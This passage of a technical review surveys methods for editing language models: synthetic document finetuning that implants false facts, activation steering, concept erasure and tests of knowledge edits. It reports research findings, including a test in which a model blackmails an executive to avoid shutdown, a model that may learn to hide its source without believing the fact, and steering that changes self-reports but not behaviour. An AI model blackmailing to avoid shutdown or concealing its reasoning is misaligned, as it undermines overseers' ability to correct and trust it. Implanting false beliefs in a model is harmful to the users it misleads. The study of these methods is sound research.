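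Getting varied documents from a language model is hard. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the documents they generated at Apollo Research. To increase variety, they put random names and a list of things to avoid in the prompts.

The amount of text needed depends on the claim. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents kept strengthening belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

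Wang and colleagues also tested true updates. For events after the model's training data ended, they compared real news reports with synthetic documents about the same events, using equal numbers of tokens. The model learned about equally well from both. This is encouraging for correcting models, but the procedure doesn't check the universe context, so an error there would go into every document.

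### Unprompted mentions

A model that trains only on text about cake temperatures can lower its loss by predicting cake temperatures everywhere. The tag counteracts this by giving the model a cue for when the topic is likely, and the web text helps by adding examples where the topic is unlikely.

Without these measures, the model brings up the implanted topic where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous backing. In their example, the edited model mentioned Relyvrio in advice on choosing a career in health policy. Web text reduced such mentions, and adding the masked tag reduced them further, but the model still made them somewhat more often than before the edit.

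The researchers also told models about their recent finetuning and asked what they had learned. Models trained without the tag and web text sometimes named the implanted topic, about equally often whether the question described the information as true or false. They apparently named the topic because it was prominent, not because they detected a falsehood.

Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem, because their models could recall an implanted fact when questioned but ignored it during tasks. They therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text too. Their training also made one model, gpt-oss-120b, trail off into random tokens or document-like text in 2% to 10% of responses, and it lowered scores on general benchmarks.

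### One model for thousands of facts

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and several hundred documents for most of them. Each training example had a fact inside a tag in the system prompt, then a document that assumed the fact was true. They computed the loss only on the document. After training, they put an unseen fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

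The main training mixture covers 1,025 facts and has about 527,000 examples. Some documents have true facts in the tag, so that the model does not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The mixture also includes ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. These examples teach the model to behave normally when the tag is absent or irrelevant.

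A model could simply follow the tag as an instruction, so Sutradhar and Roger's main measure, the belief rate, counts a response only if it acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. They report that on simple questions about unseen facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came with the first 100 facts, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. The number of documents grew along with the number of facts, but a separate test suggests that the number of facts mattered more. With 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

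The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate after 4,000 training facts was about 0.6, compared with 0.76 on the generated facts.

The model also used unseen facts in less direct ways. For example, with a tag in which Canada's capital is New York City and lies in the Himalayas, one question asks roughly how many metres above sea level the capital is. On estimates like this and on questions about consequences, the model nearly matched one trained by SDF on that fact, except for events dated after its training data ended. On practical tasks such as writing a travel guide, it cited the prompt much more often.

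It was weaker when the model was challenged. Some questions assumed the true fact, such as one about ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline from the Atlantic. In other conversations, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. Per-fact SDF held up better in both tests.

Model size may be a more serious problem. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the larger model was mostly following the tag. They also added a stage of reinforcement learning and tried the method in a test where the model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged statement that the situation was real did not clearly change how often the 27B model resorted to blackmail (8 of 120 runs with the statement, 13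 of 120 without it).

### Training against the measure

That added stage rewards the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. It raised the belief rate to about the level of per-fact SDF on some tests. But the reward is nearly the same as the measure of belief, and it also covers the model's written reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. The belief rate can also be misleading, since it reached 1.0 in one of their failed runs while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

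They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the activations, using a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an intermediate activation is pushing the model towards, including words that never appear in the answer. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. For layer $l$, the lens uses a matrix $J_l$ that approximates the effect of the running vector $h_l$ on the final one, and then applies the model's usual last step:

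$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l))$$

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. At the point where the model has just finished reading the tag, before any reinforcement learning, they found:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
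|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Per-fact SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Per-fact SDF | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model's activations showed barely more sign of falsity for false facts than for true ones. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so an outdated lens does not explain the finding.

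This is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements, from 1.74 to just over 0.3 on another set of statements, so it may have partly suppressed the signal of falsity in general. Although the count for tagged facts was near zero, the model gave up the false fact in about half of the conversations with two rebuttals. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts the model would give up.

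### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and products, and the model is supposed to treat these as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it may start treating other invented things as real too, which they call reality drift. They give the model a question such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. (Tavoxidine is made up.) They tested Qwen3-14B after training on documents about a model with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself:

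| | Unedited | SDF on the chat model | Grafted SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' invented entities | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between real and other made-up entities | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |

The Tyrell Corporation comes from the film *Blade Runner*. None of these runs used the masked tag. Adding it roughly halved the edited model's belief in fictional and made-up entities, but the model also showed the intended habit less.

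Nutter and colleagues propose their own remedy, called grafting. They suspect that SDF disturbs the effects of the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. So they train the adapter on the base model, which hasn't had that training, and add the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. With five false facts, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up entities, but belief in the implanted claims was somewhat weaker (82 out of 100, compared with 93).

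Drift also occurs when the documents concern a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 Qwen3-8B models on one false fact each and measured how well each one distinguished real entities from invented ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.94 in the original model to an average of 0.62, while their prompt-conditioned model scored 0.84. The 25 models still recognized real entities, so the loss came from accepting invented ones as real. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within noise of the original model's, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

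## How do edits to activations change what a model represents?

Edits to activations usually target a general property, such as an answer's topic or truthfulness, rather than a single fact. Nearly all rely on the idea that a model encodes such a property as a direction in its activation space.

### Properties as directions

If a direction $u$ encodes whether text is French, then $u \cdot h$ tends to be larger when the activation $h$ comes from French text. Adding a positive multiple of $u$ to an activation should then make the model treat the text as more French. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models encode properties of text, usually called features, in this way. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a two-part version by Chris Olah of Anthropic. First, features combine by addition, so the vector for informal feedback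 is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. Second, the length of the added vector reflects how strongly the feature is present.

The success of linear probes supports the hypothesis, and so does the fact that adding vectors often changes a model's output as expected. But some properties may have no single direction, and the direction a researcher finds may not be the one the model uses.

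### Adding a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is a difference between two averages. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for such methods, illustrate it with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept they collect 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$s = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

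The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the concept. The program adds the same vector at every token of the model's answer. Averaging cancels what the two sets of responses share, such as ordinary grammar, but any accidental difference remains in $s$. If the responses about the bridge are also more cheerful, steering with $s$ will add some cheerfulness.

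Adding a constant vector at every position has the same effect as a bias, a fixed term that many networks already add at each layer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inference-Time Intervention* that one can therefore store such an edit permanently, and they released a Llama 2 model with the edit built in.

### Removing a direction

To remove a property, an editor can subtract each activation's component along a direction $u$ of length one:

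$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

This operation is a projection that makes $u \cdot h'$ zero for every input. The component along $u$ therefore no longer gives any information about the property, though other directions may still encode it.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and come from two equally common classes. The class means are $(2,1)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B. The difference between them is $(2,0)$, so $u = (1,0)$, and the projection sets the first number to zero. Suppose also that the second number varies in class A but not in class B:

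| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (2, 0) or (2, 2), equally often | (0, 0) or (0, 2), equally often |
| Class B | always (0, 1) | always (0, 1) |

Before the edit, a linear classifier can label every point correctly by checking whether the first number is above 1. After the edit, both classes have the mean $(0,1)$, so any linear score $w \cdot h + b$ has the same average in both. A linear classifier trained with the usual log loss therefore does best by giving every point a probability of 50%. A nonlinear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly by measuring how far the second number is from 1, because that distance is always 1 in class A and 0 in class B.

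*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A loss is convex, as log loss is, if the average loss over several scores is never below the loss at their average. Within each class, then, a predictor's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If the class means are equal, a linear predictor's average score is the same in every class, so predicting that score everywhere does at least as well. If the means differ, a linear predictor can get a lower log loss than any constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

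Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is not a convex loss. In the example, a rule that assigns points to class A when the second number is above 1.5 gets 75% of them right, while guessing gets 50%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can also rank the classes better than chance even when their means are equal. If the second number in class A were 0 two times out of three and 3 the rest of the time, its mean would still be 1, but it would be lower than class B's value in two thirds of pairs. An evaluator who reports accuracy or ranking may therefore find that a linear score still detects a property that the edit has erased in the theorem's sense.

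Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes, write $\delta$ for the difference between the class means, $\mu$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^{\top}(h - \mu)}{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^{\top}\delta}$$

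LEACE's edit has the same form as ROME's update because both use the matrix that disturbs typical vectors least while mapping one chosen vector to a required value. For ROME, that vector is the key of the edited fact. For LEACE, it is $\delta$, which must map to zero.

The covariance in the ROME example has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If $\delta$ lies along the first axis, a projection through the mean sets the first number to its average. LEACE sets it to its average plus half of the second number's deviation, which is the best linear estimate of the original first number from the second. The second number has the same mean in both classes, so this estimate does not restore the difference between them. LEACE's average squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for the projection. *LEACE* calls its edit an oblique projection because it does not move each point straight to the nearest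 permitted one. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the special case in which the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

*LEACE* tests an editor that removes gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for biographies. After the edit, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts people's professions from these vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognized men's and women's professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the experimenters refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, so refitting restored much of the bias.

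The method of removal also affects what else the model loses. A second test erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B, starting at the bottom because each edit changes the activations in the layers above. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, while SAL, a method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

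### Learned edits and sparse features

Representation finetuning (ReFT) learns an edit by gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts a small function that changes the running vector within a low-rank subspace, meaning along only a few directions. Wu and colleagues introduced a version with a single direction $w$, called ReFT-r1:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i), \qquad h_i' = h_i + \bar{a}\,w$$

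$a_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present at token $i$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the few largest $a_i$ in the text. Training makes responses that contain the concept more probable and pushes the smaller $a_i$ towards zero. This trains $w$ both to detect the concept and to produce it. The user then steers with $h + \alpha w$ as before.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers find features without choosing the concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a long list. Its encoder computes each feature's activity $z_f$, and its decoder multiplies $z_f$ by that feature's direction $d_f$ and adds up the results. People or language models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

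To edit a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set its activity to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. All the other features cancel out, which leaves

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

So this edit also steers along a direction, but its strength depends on how active the feature already was. Setting $\alpha$ to zero switches the feature off.

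### Steering towards truthful answers

Inference-Time Intervention, from 2023, is the best-known attempt to make answers more accurate by steering. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Attention in each layer consists of parallel parts called heads, and each head contributes its own vector. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head of LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model wrote its answer, shifted each one's output by

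$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ points from the average of the false answers to the average of the true ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. They set $\alpha$ to 15.

The method also worked on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions:

| Model | True answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
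| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The figures for LLaMA come from a stricter setup, in which Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to find the directions.

A model can score perfectly on truth by always replying "I have no comment", so the benchmark multiplies the truth score by the share of informative answers. Dividing the second column by the first recovers that share. Alpaca's share barely changed, from 99% to 98%, so non-answers explain almost none of its gain on truth. Vicuna's share fell from 93% to 84%, so extra non-answers could account for about 9 points of its 33-point gain. A variant that steered individual activations instead of whole heads gave LLaMA a higher truth score than the main method did (55.3% against 45.1%), but only 71% of its answers were informative, compared with 94%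 for the main method.

Multiple-choice questions leave less room for hedging, and steering improved scores on them by only 0 to 6 points. Steering seems to have changed the answers the models generated more than how they ranked the options they were given. Putting worked examples in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering alone and 51.4% for both together.

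An edit of this kind cannot supply new facts. Each head receives the same vector for every question, and 48 fixed vectors cannot hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. When steering makes an answer correct, the facts must already be stored in the weights. Li and colleagues argue that the model stored much more knowledge than its answers showed, since the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than those answers. But a probe only has to judge an answer it is given, and guessing would get half of them right, so the gap overstates how many more questions the model could have answered correctly.

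The same directions helped a little on other tests. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions. On questions people had typed into Google, it rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, but the model had to choose between the right answer and one plausible falsehood, so guessing would score 50%.

A recent gain in mathematics also appears to come from abilities the model already had. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a short program that changed the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and made it much better at maths. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the change is equivalent to steering the model away from repeating itself, though admirers had seen it as a new way of programming weights directly. Like a ROME update, the change adds a column times a row to a matrix, which pushes the output along the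 column by an amount that depends on the current activation. Astra built the steering direction from short synthetic examples with and without repetition, which taught the model no mathematics.

Steering also has drawbacks, which grow with its strength. As Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the combined score on TruthfulQA first rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often. It also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's cross-entropy, the average log loss per token, rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity. Alpaca's rose less, from 2.56 to 2.92.

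### How reliable is steering?

*AxBench* compares steering with its alternatives on a much wider range of targets. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards each of 500 concepts and had another language model judge the responses. The judge gave 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and tested it on the other half.

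They also measured how well each method detects a concept, using the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank ReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
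| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was one of the worst at steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a property is not necessarily a good one for changing it. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent up to a point, then less prominent.

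These scores concern topics and styles, so they do not measure whether steering makes answers more accurate. They do show that a fixed difference-of-means vector can steer a response only a little before spoiling it.

SAEs may steer better than their ranking in *AxBench* suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the problem was the feature labels, which language models had written. They instead labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered out features that had little effect on the output, so the result applies to a small set of good features, not to typical ones.

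Hewitt objects to the hypothesis behind all these methods. Using gradient descent, Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, one of which makes responses negative in tone. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added, steer towards an unrelated third one. These cases contradict both parts of Olah's version of the hypothesis, which are that a longer vector gives more of the same feature and that adding two vectors combines their features.

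Hewitt searched for these vectors, so one could object that they are artificial and that averages of real activations behave better. Hewitt replies that there is no agreed definition of a natural vector, and that vectors found by gradient descent generally steer better than averages. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but they don't measure how often an ordinary steering vector behaves like one, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. Still, a researcher who has tested a vector at one strength cannot assume that it does the same thing at another strength or alongside a second edit.

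Steering can also change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of finding steering vectors on four open models. It applied the same vectors at the same strength while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions controlled self-reports and behavior, so an edit that makes a model describe itself as cautious may leave its choices as risky as before.

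### Neurons or directions?

An editor could change individual neurons instead of a direction. A neuron is one entry in the vector between the two matrices of a feed-forward block, the same vector that ROME uses as a key. An active neuron multiplies a fixed column of the second matrix by its activation and adds the result to the running vector. Each neuron is therefore a steering vector built into the model and switched on by the input. If neurons had clear meanings, an editor could use them directly, without training an autoencoder or collecting labelled examples.

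Most researchers stopped treating individual neurons as meaningful units because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. On this view, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

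In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For instance, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

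In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

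Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

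The case for neurons is weaker if a model needs many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear label, nobody could read that many to understand a single prediction.

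Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) favor learned directions over neurons in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. They test whether a set of units can reconstruct a model's activations and whether the units remain distinguishable when several are active. Neurons did well on reconstruction but poorly on distinguishability. A new type of SAE scored above 95 out of 100 on both in the language models they tested. However, the two camps may be discussing different units, because Hu and colleagues count every coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, while Goodfire and Anthropic count only the units inside feed-forward blocks. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that changing a unit will have the intended effect.

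In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons work about as well as trained directions for steering models. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, then steered with the corresponding columns. Changing a fact was harder, because they usually had to alter many neurons before a model got the fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to it. Someone editing neurons could therefore see which concepts an edit affects, but could seldom make the edit by changing a single neuron.

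## Do edits change a fact, or only which words go together?

An edit to a model's weights or activations passes the usual tests if the model produces the right word. A model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has learned that Paris is the capital of France, or only because it has learned that "France", "capital" and "Paris" tend to appear together. Learning this co-occurrence is enough to answer most test questions. But given the prompt "The capital of France is not", a model that has only linked the words will still favour "Paris", because the words associated with it are all still present.

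### Two ratios

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) turns this contrast into two measurements. Here $h$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $t$ the right answer and $t'$ a random wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. The symbol $\neg$ marks the negated prompt.

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)}, \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)}$$

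Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "London" 0.01 after "The capital of France is". The comparison ratio is 80, so the model rates the right city far more likely than the wrong one. If "Paris" still has a probability of 0.75 after "The capital of France is not", the negation ratio is only about 1.07. If that probability drops to 0.02, the negation ratio is 40.

| Comparison ratio | Negation ratio | What the model has probably learned |
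|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Nothing that favours the right answer |
| High | Near 1 | Which words go together |
| High | High | The fact |

The negation ratio compares the probability of "Paris" after "is" with its probability after "is not", and ignores all other words. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the ratio is 4, which looks fairly good, but "Paris" may still be the most probable word after "is not". A ratio near 1 can also mislead, because a model that handles "not" badly in general will get a low ratio even for facts it knows well.

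### Plain statements and indirect references

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the ratios to test whether the wording of training text affects what a model learns from it. They invented 20 pairs of facts about countries, cities and animals, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. In one pair, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for the lion. They finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on one of two kinds of text.

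The plain text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The indirect text included the answer but never stated the fact. An equivalent passage about real places would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. France appears with all three cities equally often, so co-occurrence doesn't favour any of them. To predict "green", the model has to use the fact that Paris is the capital.

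After training on plain statements, the models had high comparison ratios and negation ratios close to 1. After training on indirect references, both ratios were high. The difference also appeared when Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions:

| Question type | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (which animal is Copperton famous for?) | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
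| Reversed (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison (which of two cities' animals runs faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step (which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?) | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A test made up only of simple questions would have shown no difference. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, still showed the difference on two-step questions, scoring 35.0% after plain statements and 91.2% after indirect references.

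The large gap on two-step questions may have another cause. To predict the colour of France's capital, a model must recall the capital and then use it to find the colour in the passage. This task also takes two steps, so the indirect text may have given the models practice at combining facts as well as a better grasp of each one.

To find where the network stores each kind of learning, Zhang and colleagues also reset the finetuned weights to their earlier values layer by layer, from the bottom up or from the top down, and tracked when accuracy dropped. After finetuning on plain statements, simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After finetuning on indirect references, both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models store co-occurrence in the middle layers and factual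 associations lower down. They also cite the fact that weight editors work best in lower layers, but this is weak evidence, because Hase and colleagues had found that where an edit works is a poor guide to where the model stored the fact.

Zhang and colleagues used the same result to develop a way to improve training on plain text, which they call active forgetting. They train the model on the statements until its loss stops falling, reset the upper two thirds of the layers, and train it again. The reset removes the learned co-occurrence that had made the loss low, so the lower layers have something left to learn. In Llama 3 8B, this raised multiple-choice accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3% and two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%, which is still far below what indirect text achieved. Training only the lower layers from the start brought no real gain. They think the model then learned co-occurrence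 in those layers instead. If so, co-occurrence usually ends up in the middle layers because of how the model is trained, not because of a fixed property of the network.

The differences were smaller with real facts. On multi-step questions about recent changes to Wikipedia, the original Llama 3 8B scored 27.4%. It scored 61.3% after plain statements, 66.2% with active forgetting and 74.6% after indirect references.

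These experiments concern finetuning, not formula-based edits, but later work suggests that wording matters for edits too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. If a model's activations reflected meaning rather than wording, the paraphrase's activations would always be closer to the original's. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, those of the misleading sentence were often closer, especially around the middle layers and less so in later ones. When Rizwan and colleagues edited weights, the effects spread to prompts that shared words with the edited one. We would expect this from ROME's formula if its keys also reflect wording, because an edit changes the output most for keys similar to the edited one.

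Predicting the next word can teach a model more than which words occur together. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on transcripts of speech to children. They gave "book" one token in descriptions of the scene and an unrelated token in speech, so the models had to learn that the two belonged together. The models did learn this, and simple co-occurrence could not fully explain how much a book in the scene helped them predict the spoken word. However, a link between a word and a thing is simpler than a fact about a named person.

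### Negating an edited fact

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of weight edits, applying nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They tested every combination of affirmative and negated edits with affirmative and negated prompts. For Darrieux, the edit was either that her mother tongue is English or that it is not, and the test prompt ended in "is" or "is not".

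They counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edit target ("English") in each case. For MEMIT on Llama 3 8B the figures were:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
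| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

If the edits had changed a fact, the values in the columns where edit and test disagree should be close to zero. On Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact for editing many facts at once, models edited with each of the nine methods gave the target in 67% to 77% of negated tests. Results for Qwen2.5 were similar, with MEMIT's rate falling only from 93.4% to 72.2%.

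On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the target in at most 8.2% of the negated tests after editing with any of the nine methods. This is a clear exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all the methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. They also write that error rates are usually higher there than on the other datasets, but the rates they report are lower, and they don't explain why this dataset differs.

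The exception is less impressive by the more lenient measure, which only compares the target with the old answer. After "is not", a model that had really learned that Darrieux spoke English should prefer "French". But MEMIT's target still ranked above the old answer in 91.4% of negated tests on Multi-CounterFact and 80.3% on Wiki-CounterFact. So on Wiki-CounterFact, adding "not" usually moved the target out of first place but left it above the old answer.

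In the last column of the table, the model answers "English" after an edit whose text denies it. This happens because the editors search for a value vector that makes "English" probable at the end of the edit prompt, and nothing in that search makes "English" less probable elsewhere when the prompt contains "not". The edit also had no new fact to add, since a model that gives French as Darrieux's native language already implies that she did not grow up with English.

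### True or false?

In a second test, Liu and colleagues told the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and label statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. The target word is no longer the answer in this test, so a link between "Darrieux" and "English" does not by itself produce the word "True".

On Multi-CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT produced the target in 98.2% of ordinary tests but accepted only 64.6% of the statements. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Llama 3's lowest figures were on MQuAKE, at 96.7% and 32.8%. In one exception to this drop, EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, installed only 38.2% of its MQuAKE edits in Qwen2.5, but the model accepted 74.1% of the matching statements.

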